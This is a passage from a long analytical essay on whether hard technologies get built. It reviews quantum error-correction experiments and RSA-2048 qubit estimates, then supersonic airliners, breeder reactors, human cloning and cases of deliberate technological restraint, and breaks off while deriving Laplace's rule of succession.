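Kalai thinks that such a weak device can't be accurate enough to run a good error-correcting code. Engineers would need error correction to build the very parts that error correction requires, a bootstrapping problem like the one Bostrom saw in nanotechnology. Kalai therefore predicted that attempts to reduce the noise would stall before anyone could convincingly outperform ordinary computers or build good logical qubits. But his argument about computing power describes what happens as machines grow while the noise stays fixed. It doesn't establish how far engineers can reduce the noise in a machine of a hundred qubits, which is large enough for a first test of error correction.

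In *The Case Against Quantum Computing* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), Mikhail Dyakonov, a theoretical physicist at the University of Montpellier, argued that a useful quantum computer would have too many continuously varying quantities to control. He took 1,000 qubits as the minimum for such a machine, whose state would have about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes. He asked whether people could ever learn to control that many and answered, "No, never." He also objected that the threshold theorem rests on idealised assumptions, and that theorists had not established how closely real hardware must meet them.

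The figure of 10³⁰⁰ is right, but nobody has to control the amplitudes one by one. A thousand coins also have about 10³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and bending a single coin changes all the probabilities at once. Quantum computer operators likewise adjust one or two qubits at a time, so their work grows with the number of qubits and gates. Dyakonov's complaint about assumptions is harder to answer, because only experiments can show whether thousands of qubits stay as accurate as a few.

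### Larger codes with fewer errors

Google carried out the first convincing test with Willow, a superconducting chip of 105 qubits. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes storing one logical qubit in surface codes, which lay the qubits out in a square grid, at distances 3, 5 and 7. Each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, to about 1,430 errors per million cycles of checking at distance 7. The largest logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Live Science gives a lower error rate for Willow, 772 per million.

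The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) later also reached distance 7 on a superconducting chip, and TecnoAndroid's *Google sotto pressione* reports that the chip's errors fell by a factor of 1.4 per step. In June 2026 Atom Computing (2026) announced that larger codes also reduced errors in its machine, which uses neutral atoms as qubits.

The best result so far comes from the American-British company Quantinuum. Its machine, Helios, holds 98 charged barium atoms and can move them so that any two can interact. In October 2026 Lavasani and colleagues reported tests of a colour code, which lays out the qubits in a honeycomb pattern. Each run lasted 20 cycles.

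| Code distance | Data qubits | Data and check qubits | Failed runs | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 5 |

On average, each step cut the errors by a factor of about 12. A new technique that uses laser pulses to recover atoms that have slipped out of the two states representing 0 and 1 contributed to this reduction. The result at distance 7 rests on only three failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 per million. The first step reduced the errors by a factor of 14 and the second by only 7 or 8, but there are too few failures to tell whether the improvement is slowing down.

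Kalai's theory predicted that this would not happen. In December 2024 he urged caution on his blog about all of Google's claims, which he thought might stem from serious methodological errors. He and his colleagues had spent years examining the data behind an earlier Google experiment. His caution was a reasonable reply to one laboratory, but it is much less convincing now that rivals with very different machines have found the same effect. The Helios paper has not yet passed peer review, but Google's and USTC's results appeared in leading journals.

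Kalai's worry about correlated errors is harder to dismiss. Google's researchers also tested a simpler code, which protects against only one kind of flip, at distances up to 29. They found bursts of errors about once an hour, or once in 3 billion cycles. A useful machine may need an error rate of one in a trillion, so the bursts would have to become about 300 times rarer or the code would have to withstand them. On Google's earlier chips, bursts came about every ten seconds. Design changes made them much less frequent, which suggests that they are more an engineering problem than a limit set by nature.

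On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues found that check results were correlated only with others from the same cycle or the cycles immediately before and after it. But they ran their largest code for 580,000 cycles in total, far too few to detect an event that happens once in billions of cycles.

The same experiments are weaker evidence against Dyakonov, who was asking about thousands of qubits. Lavasani and colleagues ran six copies of the smallest code, and two of the middle one, side by side, so every test on Helios used between 73 and 78 qubits. The results therefore don't show whether qubits stay as accurate in larger machines.

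### How many more qubits a useful machine would need

If the factor of 12 holds, six more steps would divide five errors per million by 12⁶, or about 3 million, leaving 1.7 errors per trillion cycles. A seventh step would leave 0.14. Six steps lead to distance 19 and seven to distance 21. The colour code uses (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits at distance d, so each logical qubit would need 271 data qubits at distance 19 or 331 at distance 21.

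Quantinuum projects that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits, compared with 900,000 in a competing superconducting system, according to Live Science. That figure of 300 per logical qubit is consistent with counting only the data qubits. Including a full set of check qubits would raise it to 541 or 661 per logical qubit, unless the machine reused the same check qubits for several groups of data qubits.

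The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends heavily on how much each increase in code distance reduces the error rate. Starting from Willow's 1,430 errors per million and dividing by 2.14 at each step, Google would need 28 more steps to get below one error in a trillion. The code would then have a distance of 63 and use almost 8,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit. Engineers therefore gain more from improving physical qubits than from just adding more of them.

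A different code could also save qubits. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such code on Helios, with about 46 errors per million cycles. The code needs only 10 physical qubits per logical qubit, according to The Vanguard USA.

Trapped ions are at a serious disadvantage in speed. Willow completes a cycle of checks in about a microsecond. Lavasani and colleagues describe decoders that need a few hundred microseconds per cycle as about ten times faster than Helios itself, which implies that a Helios cycle takes several milliseconds. At a thousandth of the speed, a five-day calculation would take nearly fourteen years. The actual slowdown may be smaller, because ions can perform some logical operations in fewer cycles.

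### Computing with logical qubits

A quantum computer also has to operate on its logical qubits without exposing them to errors. On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of gates on pairs of logical qubits and found about 70 errors per million gates at distance 5, compared with about 950 for the same operations on bare physical qubits.

At distance 5, a gate's error rate was about twice that of storage, which produced 38 errors per million cycles. The Vanguard USA, citing New Scientist, puts the gap at roughly ten times, but it compares the gates with storage in the larger distance-7 code. A gate between two distance-7 logical qubits would need 146 physical qubits, more than Helios has.

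USTC has also operated on logical qubits, but with far more errors. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) stretched, joined and split distance-3 surface codes on a 107-qubit chip to move logical qubits and perform three basic gates. The gate that acts on two logical qubits had an average fidelity of 0.643, where 1 is perfect and random output would score 0.25.

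The USTC group published its work in *Science* on 4 December, according to *我国学者在量子纠错领域达到关键里程碑* (王, 2026). Zhu Xiaobo, one of the group's leaders, said in that article that in simulations, physical error rates had to fall by about half before larger codes clearly improved all the gates. USTC has therefore shown how to compute with surface codes, but not yet that a larger code improves the computation.

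The gates in both experiments are Clifford gates. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of these, so a quantum computer also needs another kind of gate, usually the T gate, to gain an advantage. Engineers perform the T gate using qubits specially prepared in what they call magic states. Lavasani and colleagues say that preparing these states accurately, with errors that fall as the code grows, is the main piece still missing. They also decoded their results after the experiment, whereas a full computation would need a decoder that keeps up with the machine.

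### IBM's claim to have beaten ordinary computers

Researchers have tried to outperform ordinary computers with quantum machines much too small to run Shor's algorithm. In 2019 Google's 53-qubit chip took 200 seconds to sample the output of random circuits, a task that Google estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers cut the time on ordinary computers to days, then hours, then minutes. Eventually they produced better samples than the chip had, in less time.

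In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on what they called 70 logical qubits. IBM's research director said that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". But these logical qubits are much less protected than those on Willow and Helios. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* that the machine detects errors but doesn't correct them, and that they discard every run in which a check finds one. In the current version of the experiment, which encodes 64 qubits in 76 physical ones, they keep about one run in 2,600. They acknowledge that they can't keep doing this indefinitely as circuits grow.

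Other researchers soon simulated the original version, in which the qubits formed a line. IBM's team then joined the ends to make a ring, which is harder to simulate. In November Qiu and colleagues reproduced that calculation too, with eight graphics processors:

| | IBM's quantum computer | Eight graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Running time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
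| Guaranteed fidelity | at least 0.349 | at least 0.908 |

According to Qiu and colleagues, the checks that made IBM's result trustworthy also made it easier to simulate. T gates could go only where they would not trigger the checks. Most of those places were near the end of the circuit, where a T gate adds little to the computation needed for simulation.

Kalai was right to distrust claims of this kind, but this episode doesn't support his reason. He expected noise to make a quantum computer's output easy to calculate. Qiu and colleagues were able to calculate something close to the noise-free output because of the circuit's structure.

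### The shrinking cost of breaking RSA-2048

Fusion researchers kept discovering new obstacles, whereas estimates of the size of the quantum computer needed to run Shor's algorithm have fallen sharply. In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues described a design that needed about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish cryptographer Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019. Gidney reduced it again in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025).

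| Year | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fowler and colleagues | about 1 billion | about a day |
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Gidney | under 1 million | under a week |

The requirement fell by a factor of a thousand in thirteen years, halving about every sixteen months. The last two estimates assume the same hardware, with one error per thousand operations and a microsecond per cycle, so the difference between them comes entirely from better methods. Gidney used a form of arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, packed idle qubits more tightly and prepared magic states with fewer resources.

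Part of the reduction in qubits comes from running the computer for longer. Twenty million qubits running for 8 hours make 160 million qubit-hours, and a million running for a full week make 168 million. The trade is still worthwhile, because building twenty times as many qubits is much harder than waiting a few days.

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), a proposal from the Australian company Iceberg Quantum, lowers the figure to under 100,000 physical qubits. Its codes protect more logical qubits with the same number of physical ones, but they need connections between distant qubits, which are difficult to make on a flat chip.

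Estimates of the qubits required can fall without any machine improving. Willow, Helios and USTC's chip each have about a hundred qubits, and a machine that met Gidney's requirement would need almost ten thousand times as many. It would also have to run for days, while the longest error-correction tests have lasted hours.

### Forecasts and roadmaps

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Sevilla and Riedel collected the qubit counts and error rates of existing machines and extrapolated from them, assuming that both would keep improving exponentially. They estimated a less than 5% chance that a superconducting machine would demonstrate fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and a less than 5% chance that any quantum computer would be able to break RSA-2048 before 2039.

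The first forecast has held up fairly well. By the end of 2025, superconducting machines could store a logical qubit with fewer errors as the code grew, but nobody had shown the same improvement in a fault-tolerant computation on such a machine. The second forecast now looks too confident. Sevilla and Riedel called their assumptions about hardware generally optimistic, but they could not have known how far Gidney would lower the requirement.

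The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that advises financial firms, surveys experts on when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within a day. In the 2024 edition of its *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, their average estimate of the chance of this happening within ten years was between 19% and 34%. In the 2025 edition it was between 28% and 49%, and for fifteen years between 51% and 70%. The averages are ranges because the experts choose from broad bands of probability.

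The respondents work on quantum computing, so the survey probably leaves out most of the people who think it is hopeless. The panel also changes from year to year, which could account for some of the rise. Still, the experts had new evidence, since Google announced Willow's results and Gidney lowered his estimate between the two editions.

Companies give earlier dates for smaller machines. IBM plans to complete Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates, in 2029. Quantinuum expects its fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, to be available by the same year, according to The Vanguard USA. Meeting these dates would not mean that RSA-2048 could be broken by then, because Gidney's method needs roughly 1,400 logical qubits and several billion gates.

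Quantum companies have a mixed record with deadlines. In 2020 IBM promised chips of 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and delivered each on time. In 2018 the American company Rigetti promised a 128-qubit machine within a year and did not deliver it. IBM met its deadlines better than anyone has in fusion, but its promises were about the number of physical qubits. A promise about logical qubits also depends on error rates, which a company can't improve simply by making a larger chip.

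The US defence research agency DARPA has set a stricter test. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is examining whether any company can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than the machine costs to run. That is close to what "practical machine" means for a power plant. Demonstrations so far fall well short, because none has produced a result that a customer needed and could not get more cheaply from an ordinary computer.

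### What a practical machine would be good for

Breaking encryption is the best-understood use of quantum computers, but it will probably become less valuable before anyone can do it. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and organisations have begun switching to them. A machine built in 2040 could still decrypt old messages that somebody had intercepted and stored, but this would interest intelligence agencies more than ordinary customers.

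Companies also hope to use quantum computers for searching and scheduling, but the known advantage there is usually much smaller than in factoring. An algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 can find one item among a trillion in about 785,000 steps, whereas an ordinary computer needs half a trillion on average. But error correction makes each quantum step slow. If a step took a tenth of a second, the search would take about 22 hours. An ordinary processor that checked a billion items per second would take less than nine minutes on average.

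Chemistry and materials science are more promising, because electrons in molecules obey quantum mechanics and a quantum computer can represent them directly. Researchers often target the cluster of iron and molybdenum atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Fertiliser factories do this at high temperature and pressure. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that a machine with 4 million physical qubits could calculate the cluster's lowest energy in under four days. Chemists would still have to turn that knowledge into a working catalyst.

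Smaller machines may also be useful. According to The Vanguard USA, Thomas Wong of Creighton University told New Scientist that known useful applications would need on the order of 100 logical qubits, which is within the range companies promise for 2029. But these machines would also compete with ordinary computers. In 2023, another group that included Lee found no evidence yet of an exponential quantum advantage in chemistry across most molecules, because approximate methods on ordinary computers often work well. Customers would therefore have reason to buy a quantum computer only for the molecules on which those methods fail.

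## Supersonic airliners, breeder reactors and human cloning: technologies abandoned, sidelined or forbidden

Nobody has built a fusion power plant or a large quantum computer, so nobody knows whether customers would want one. Engineers have built supersonic airliners and breeder reactors, which can make more nuclear fuel than they use, and biologists have cloned monkeys. Yet no airline flies supersonically today, only a few countries run large breeders, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Physics was not the main obstacle in any of these three cases.

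The energy scholar Vaclav Smil sorts disappointing inventions into three classes in *Invention and Innovation* (2023). People welcomed some, such as leaded petrol and the insecticide DDT, and later regretted them. Others, including airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight, were supposed to dominate their markets and never did. People are still waiting for the rest, including fusion power. Human cloning doesn't fit any class well, because few people ever looked forward to it.

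### Concorde and its rivals

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together. It first flew in 1969, and British Airways and Air France began carrying passengers in it on 21 January 1976. It crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound in about three and a half hours, half the time an ordinary jet took. Airlines had once held options on more than seventy, but the manufacturers built twenty, including prototypes, and fourteen entered service, seven with each of the two airlines.

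Concorde carried about 100 passengers and up to 95 tonnes of fuel, most of which it burned on an Atlantic crossing. A Boeing 747 could take about four times as many people across on a similar amount of fuel. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, before Concorde had carried a paying passenger.

It was also loud. An aircraft that flies faster than sound overtakes its own pressure waves, which pile up into a shock wave. People on the ground hear this as a boom along the whole supersonic part of the route. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by producing 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land.

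Concorde's American competitor never flew. President Kennedy announced the programme in 1963, and Boeing won the contract with a design larger and faster than Concorde. Airlines reserved 122 aircraft, but the government paid most of the development costs. Opponents objected to the noise, the expense and possible damage to the ozone layer. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop the funding, and Boeing abandoned its two unfinished prototypes. The Soviet Tu-144 first flew two months before Concorde, but carried passengers for only seven months, in 1977 and 1978.

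A Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in November 2001, when few people wanted to fly, and maintaining such a small, ageing fleet was expensive. Air France stopped flying Concorde in May 2003 and British Airways in October.

Bans on supersonic flight over land protected people on the ground, but they clearly reduced Concorde's market. Airlines could still fly it over the oceans, yet only two bought it, both state-owned at the time. Its running costs would probably have kept the fleet small even without the bans. Supporters can fairly reply that overland routes would have justified a bigger fleet, and that a second generation of aircraft might have been cheaper to run.

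### Boom's attempt at a successor

The American company Boom Supersonic has gone furthest towards a new supersonic airliner. According to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), its planned Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at 1.7 times the speed of sound, for about business-class fares. Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders. Overture would have no afterburners, which caused much of Concorde's noise and fuel use, according to UNIAN's *У США побудують новий "Конкорд"* (2026).

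In early 2025 Boom's small test aircraft, XB-1, flew faster than sound without anyone on the ground hearing a boom. This works only slightly above the speed of sound, when the warmer air near the ground bends the shock waves back upwards, so it would not silence Overture at full speed. NASA's experimental X-59 instead has a long, thin shape meant to soften the boom. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the American ban.

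Boom's main problem is the engine. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other large manufacturers declined to join, so Boom decided to build its own. On 21 November 2026 it first ran the engine's core, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and drives a turbine with the hot gas. The run was deliberately short, and the chief executive said the company had put the chance of success below 50%. Ryan (2026), in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, describes the run as the start of ground testing. Boom expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027.

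Boom planned to pay for its Overture airliner partly by selling a version of the engine to generate electricity for data centres. The first customer for these turbines ordered 29 for $1.25 billion, but the deal collapsed in September. Boom was aiming to have Overture ready in 2029, but Scott Kirby, the head of Boom's customer United Airlines, said in October that it would take longer (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

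### How a breeder reactor makes fuel

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Ordinary reactors get most of their energy from the rare kind. A breeder turns the common kind into plutonium-239, which is also a good fuel:

1. A fast neutron splits a plutonium nucleus, which releases energy and about three new neutrons.
2. One of the new neutrons splits another plutonium nucleus and keeps the reaction going.
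3. Another enters a uranium-238 nucleus, either in the core or in a "blanket" of uranium around it. Over the next few days this nucleus decays into plutonium and replaces the one that split.
4. The third neutron is a surplus. Some of these escape or go to waste, but each one that enters uranium-238 adds to the stock of fuel.

If a reactor makes 120 plutonium nuclei for every 100 it destroys, 100 can replace the fuel it used and the other 20 can go toward starting another reactor. The reactor makes this plutonium from uranium-238, which it uses up.

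Plutonium releases more neutrons when fast neutrons hit it than when slow ones do. Water slows neutrons down, so almost all breeder designs use a different coolant, usually liquid sodium. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, a 2010 history by Cochran, Feiveson and other arms-control experts, says breeders could extract up to a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram of uranium as conventional reactors do. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States puts the factor at about 60, according to Power Magazine.

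An experimental breeder reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in 1951. Laue, Efimenko and O'Hara report for the International Atomic Energy Agency that experimental reactors in Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States proved that breeding works. Breeders therefore passed the demonstration stage long ago.

### Why planners expected thousands of breeders

In the 1960s and 1970s, planners thought nuclear power would grow very quickly and cheap uranium would soon run out. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, but believed domestic uranium could support less than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors, so breeders would have to supply the rest. The commission also assumed that within 15 years breeders would cost no more to build than ordinary reactors.

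President Nixon promised in 1971 to demonstrate a successful breeder reactor by 1980. Advocates in the 1970s predicted that the world would have thousands of them by about 2010.

The growth forecast was the largest error. According to Cochran and colleagues, the forecast 2,000 gigawatts would have supplied about four times the electricity that Americans used in 2008. Actual nuclear capacity that year was about 100 gigawatts.

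Governments spent heavily on these expectations. Eight countries in Western Europe, North America and Asia reported spending about $50 billion, in 2007 dollars, on nuclear fission research between 1974 and 2007. That figure overstates what breeders cost in those countries because it includes research on ordinary reactors. But it leaves out most French spending, and France's largest breeder, Superphénix, alone cost an estimated $14 billion. The Soviet Union and Russia spent an estimated $12 billion on breeders.

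### Cheap uranium and sodium fires

Prospectors found much more uranium than planners had expected, and slower growth in nuclear power reduced the demand for it. A rough calculation shows why this was so damaging. Cochran and colleagues say that few people expect a breeder to cost less than 25% more to build than an ordinary reactor, which was about $1,000 extra for each kilowatt of capacity. If the owner pays 10% a year on that money and the reactor runs 90% of the time, the extra cost is

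$1,000 × 0.10 ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.9) ≈ 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

At $130 per kilogram, uranium adds only about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour from an ordinary reactor. A breeder that needed no newly mined uranium would save that 0.3 cents but cost an extra 1.3 cents. The price of uranium would have to exceed $560 per kilogram before the owner broke even, even without counting the cost of separating plutonium from used fuel. The price was below $50 for most of the period from 1970 to 2009.

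Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, still expects uranium to become scarce. It cites an estimate that the roughly 8 million tonnes in explored deposits could run out between 2060 and 2090. Cochran and colleagues reply that companies have not looked for most of the uranium that exists, and quote geological estimates of 50 to 126 million tonnes still to be found at up to $130 per kilogram. Known reserves are a poor guide to what is left, because companies have little reason to search for uranium they can't sell for decades.

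The reactors were also unreliable. Sodium carries heat well and doesn't need high pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water. Every sodium-cooled power plant has to pass heat from sodium to water through thin metal walls, and a small leak can start a fire. The BN-600, a large Soviet breeder, had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, 14 of which caused fires. Japan's Monju reactor had a serious fire in 1995, months after it first supplied electricity. It hardly ran again, and the government decided in 2016 to scrap it.

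Even a minor repair to a sodium-cooled breeder reactor can take months, because workers have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and wash out the residue without causing an explosion. Superphénix produced less than 7% of the electricity it could have generated at full power, compared with an average of about 80% for ordinary reactors.

Some governments also tried to stop breeders on principle, because a breeder's fuel has to go through a plant that separates plutonium, which can be used in bombs. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium separated for its breeder programme. In response, President Carter tried in 1977 to cancel the main American project, on the Clinch River in Tennessee. Congress kept paying for it, and President Reagan revived it in 1981. Fear of nuclear weapons had delayed the reactor, but Congress cut off the money in 1983 mainly because the estimated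 cost had risen from $699 million to more than $4 billion.

### Breeder reactors in 2026

Russia, India and China did not give up.

| Reactor | Country | Electrical power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-600 | Russia | 600 MW | in service since 1980 |
| BN-800 | Russia | 800 MW | in service since 2015 |
| PFBR | India | 500 MW | first chain reaction in April; not yet complete |
| CFR-600, unit 1 | China | 600 MW | connected to the grid in 2024 |
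| CFR-600, unit 2 | China | 600 MW | probably began trial operation in the autumn |

The BN-600 returned to full power in October after repairs, and its operators hope to run it until at least 2040, according to Kommersant's *На Белоярской АЭС энергоблок №3 вывели на полную мощность после ремонта* (2026). RusCable's *Энергоблок №4 Белоярской АЭС БН-800 выведен в плановый ремонт с модернизацией* (2026) reports that the BN-800 shut down that month for planned maintenance and refuelling. In November RusCable published Rosatom's claim that the BN-800 had begun testing fuel made with plutonium from its own used fuel. If the claim is right, a large power reactor has completed the full fuel cycle that planners imagined, though only with experimental fuel. TASS's *Nine fast-neutron reactors to be built in Russia by 2042* (2026) reports Rosatom's next plans.

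In 2010, Cochran and colleagues noted that India expected to finish its Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR) that year. The reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *India's PFBR achieves first criticality in major nuclear milestone* (2026). Aaj Tak's *भारत का न्यूक्लियर विस्तार प्लान* (2026) reports that the operator hopes to complete it by March 2027.

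China has been much faster. *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) relies on Chinese sources because there has been no official announcement. Satellite images of warm water are consistent with its conclusion, but both units release their cooling water at the same place, so the warm water could have come from the first. If Zhang is right, China built the second reactor in about six years and on schedule.

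Not all of these reactors breed fuel as the early planners intended. The first core of China's first unit contains enriched uranium from Russia, and Zhang's sources indicate that the second unit uses it too. Reactors fueled this way still depend on uranium mining.

The BN-600 comes closest to a practical machine, with more than forty years of useful service. Its record depends partly on its operators' willingness to keep running it despite the fires, and state support makes its true cost hard to judge. Cochran and colleagues find that no breeder programme has produced a reactor anywhere near competitive with ordinary ones, though one of them, the Russian contributor Gennadi Pshakin, disagrees with the others' pessimism about the future.

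Breeder reactors are a better test than fusion of the claim that a sound design and fifty years of serious funding will produce a practical machine. The physics worked by 1951 and several governments funded breeders generously, but in 2001 no breeder could compete on price. The claim therefore failed, if a practical machine has to be affordable.

### Human cloning

In July 1996 researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. They removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep's udder, and placed the embryo in the womb of a third sheep. They made 277 of these fused eggs and got one lamb.

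The method is inefficient because the nucleus of an adult cell has chemical settings suited to that cell's function, and the egg often fails to reset them. Many cloned embryos die before birth, and some of the animals born have serious defects. Biologists have nevertheless cloned mice, cattle, pigs, cats and dogs.

The closest evidence for humans comes from monkeys. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported that they had placed 79 embryos, cloned from the cells of a fetus, in 21 surrogate mothers. Two healthy monkeys were born. When they used cells from adult monkeys, they placed 181 embryos in 42 surrogates, and the only two monkeys born soon died. If cloning from adult human cells had the same results, many women would miscarry and the only two babies born would soon die.

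Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. A company linked to a UFO religion announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. In 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, so the first stage of the process works in people.

Dozens of countries forbid reproductive cloning. Britain banned it in 2001, and France has treated it since 2004 as a crime against the human species, with a maximum sentence of 30 years in prison. A Council of Europe protocol and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibit it. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States has no federal law against it, although several states ban it.

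Risk and weak demand, rather than these laws, are much of the reason there are no cloned people. Most infertile couples can turn to IVF or donated eggs and sperm. A clone would be a much younger identical twin of an existing person, which isn't what most people want from a child. Companies clone pets and polo ponies for customers who can pay tens of thousands of dollars, but even that market is small.

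In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had defied his country's rules and the opinion of nearly all his colleagues, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Gene editing was easy enough for one determined scientist to attempt with a small team. This suggests that disapproval alone would not have stopped everyone from cloning a human, and that cloning's high failure rate has helped to deter attempts. If cloning became as safe as IVF, the laws against it would be seriously tested for the first time.

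### When people resist a valuable technology

Deliberate restraint is one way for effort to end, and it is different from losing interest in a bad product. The research group AI Impacts has tried to collect clear examples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases that meet three conditions:

- somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology;
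- they did not pursue it; and
- they held back because of harm that would not directly affect them, such as ethical objections or risks to other people.

The group wants to know when such concerns can overcome large incentives, partly because the answer could help predict how attitudes to dangerous AI systems will affect AI development. It searches widely for possible cases, chooses a promising one and estimates how much value people gave up and why. The group's project description includes no rating of the strength of the evidence, and a search for cases that "might" qualify does not show that restraint is common.

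The three conditions are demanding. Supersonic flight meets them only in part, because the sonic boom harmed people on the ground but the airlines paid for the fuel themselves. Carter's opposition to breeders was real restraint, but the United States probably gave up nothing valuable. Human cloning meets the last two conditions, but the value lost was probably small.

People looking for stronger examples have suggested geoengineering, CFCs and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can show whether it works much sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease. Developers had covid vaccine candidates early in 2020, when a few weeks could have saved many lives, but they used conventional trials. The potential value was enormous and concern for volunteers was a major reason for holding back, so challenge trials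 fit the conditions well. Researchers can't be sure how much time one would have saved, since they would first have needed to prepare a safe dose of the virus, and factories would still have needed time to make the vaccine.

CFCs are a weaker example of restraint. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, but people had already used them for decades, and manufacturers found substitutes for uses such as refrigeration, which made restraint much easier. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as reflecting sunlight, is harder to judge. Opposition has stopped some experiments, but the benefits would be spread across the world, so no single actor has turned down a large private gain.

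Temporary restraint can also matter. A patchwork of laws, cautious funders and disapproving colleagues can delay a capability for decades, although Bostrom is right that only a worldwide and lasting refusal could prevent it from ever arriving. Supporters of a pause in AI development usually ask for a delay of decades at most.

### Whether the completion conjecture survives

A defender of Bostrom's technological completion conjecture can accept all of this, because Bostrom never claimed that people would use every capability they obtained. Concorde carried passengers for 27 years, and breeder reactors are running now. Cloning works in monkeys, so researchers could probably clone a human if they accepted enough failures. In each case humanity has the capability or could probably get it, but the technology has not come into wide use.

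This reply works as a defence of his wording, but it makes regaining a capability sound easier than it may be. Boom, founded in 2014, could learn from Concorde and had much better computers, but twelve years later it has not flown an airliner. The factories and suppliers that built Concorde are gone, and many of its engineers have retired or died. China's breeders are better evidence that a determined government can return to an old idea quickly, though Russia had maintained the technology and supplied the fuel.

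The reply is also little help to people who need a forecast, because most of them care about how widely a technology will be used. An airline buying aircraft in 1970 needed to know how its customers would travel in 1990, and knowing that supersonic flight was possible would not have told it that. A few working examples of some technologies are enough to matter, as with nuclear weapons in 1945, but airliners and power stations change ordinary life only when many people use them.

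The breeder forecasts did lasting damage because several countries built plants to separate plutonium from used fuel, largely to fuel the first breeders, and kept running them when the breeders did not arrive. By 2010 these programmes had left the world with about 250 tonnes of separated, weapons-usable plutonium. Cochran and colleagues assume that a modern warhead needs about 5 kilograms, which would make this enough for roughly 50,000 warheads.

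## Base rates: what years of failure say about eventual success

Physicists have been trying to build a fusion power plant since about 1951, without success. Probability theory can show how strongly those 75 years of failure count against fusion power arriving soon, or ever, but the answer depends on how hard the task seemed before anyone tried it.

### Why failure lowers the odds

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be easy or hard. Researchers have a 10% chance of succeeding in any year they try if it is easy, and a 0.1% chance if it is hard. Before anyone starts, the chance of success in the first year is the average of the two, or about 5%.

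Suppose twenty years pass without success. The probability of this is 12% for an easy technology (0.9²⁰) and 98% for a hard one (0.999²⁰). The chance that this technology is easy has therefore fallen from 50% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.98), or 11%. The chance of success in the following year has fallen from 5% to 1.2%.

Statisticians call this yearly figure the hazard rate, the chance that something happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. In this example, the hazard rate fell even though the technology never got harder, because forecasters learned from twenty failures that it was probably the hard kind.

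### Laplace's rule of succession

A real technology could have any yearly chance of success, not just one of two. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed this difficulty when he asked how confident people should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the Sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before anyone had seen a sunrise.

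For a technology, years of research take the place of days, and every year so far has been a failure. The chance of a run of failures can be found without calculus. Choose p at random between 0 and 1. Then draw another random number for each year, and count the year as a success if its number is below p. All n years fail only if p is the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of n failures in a row is

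1/(n + 1).

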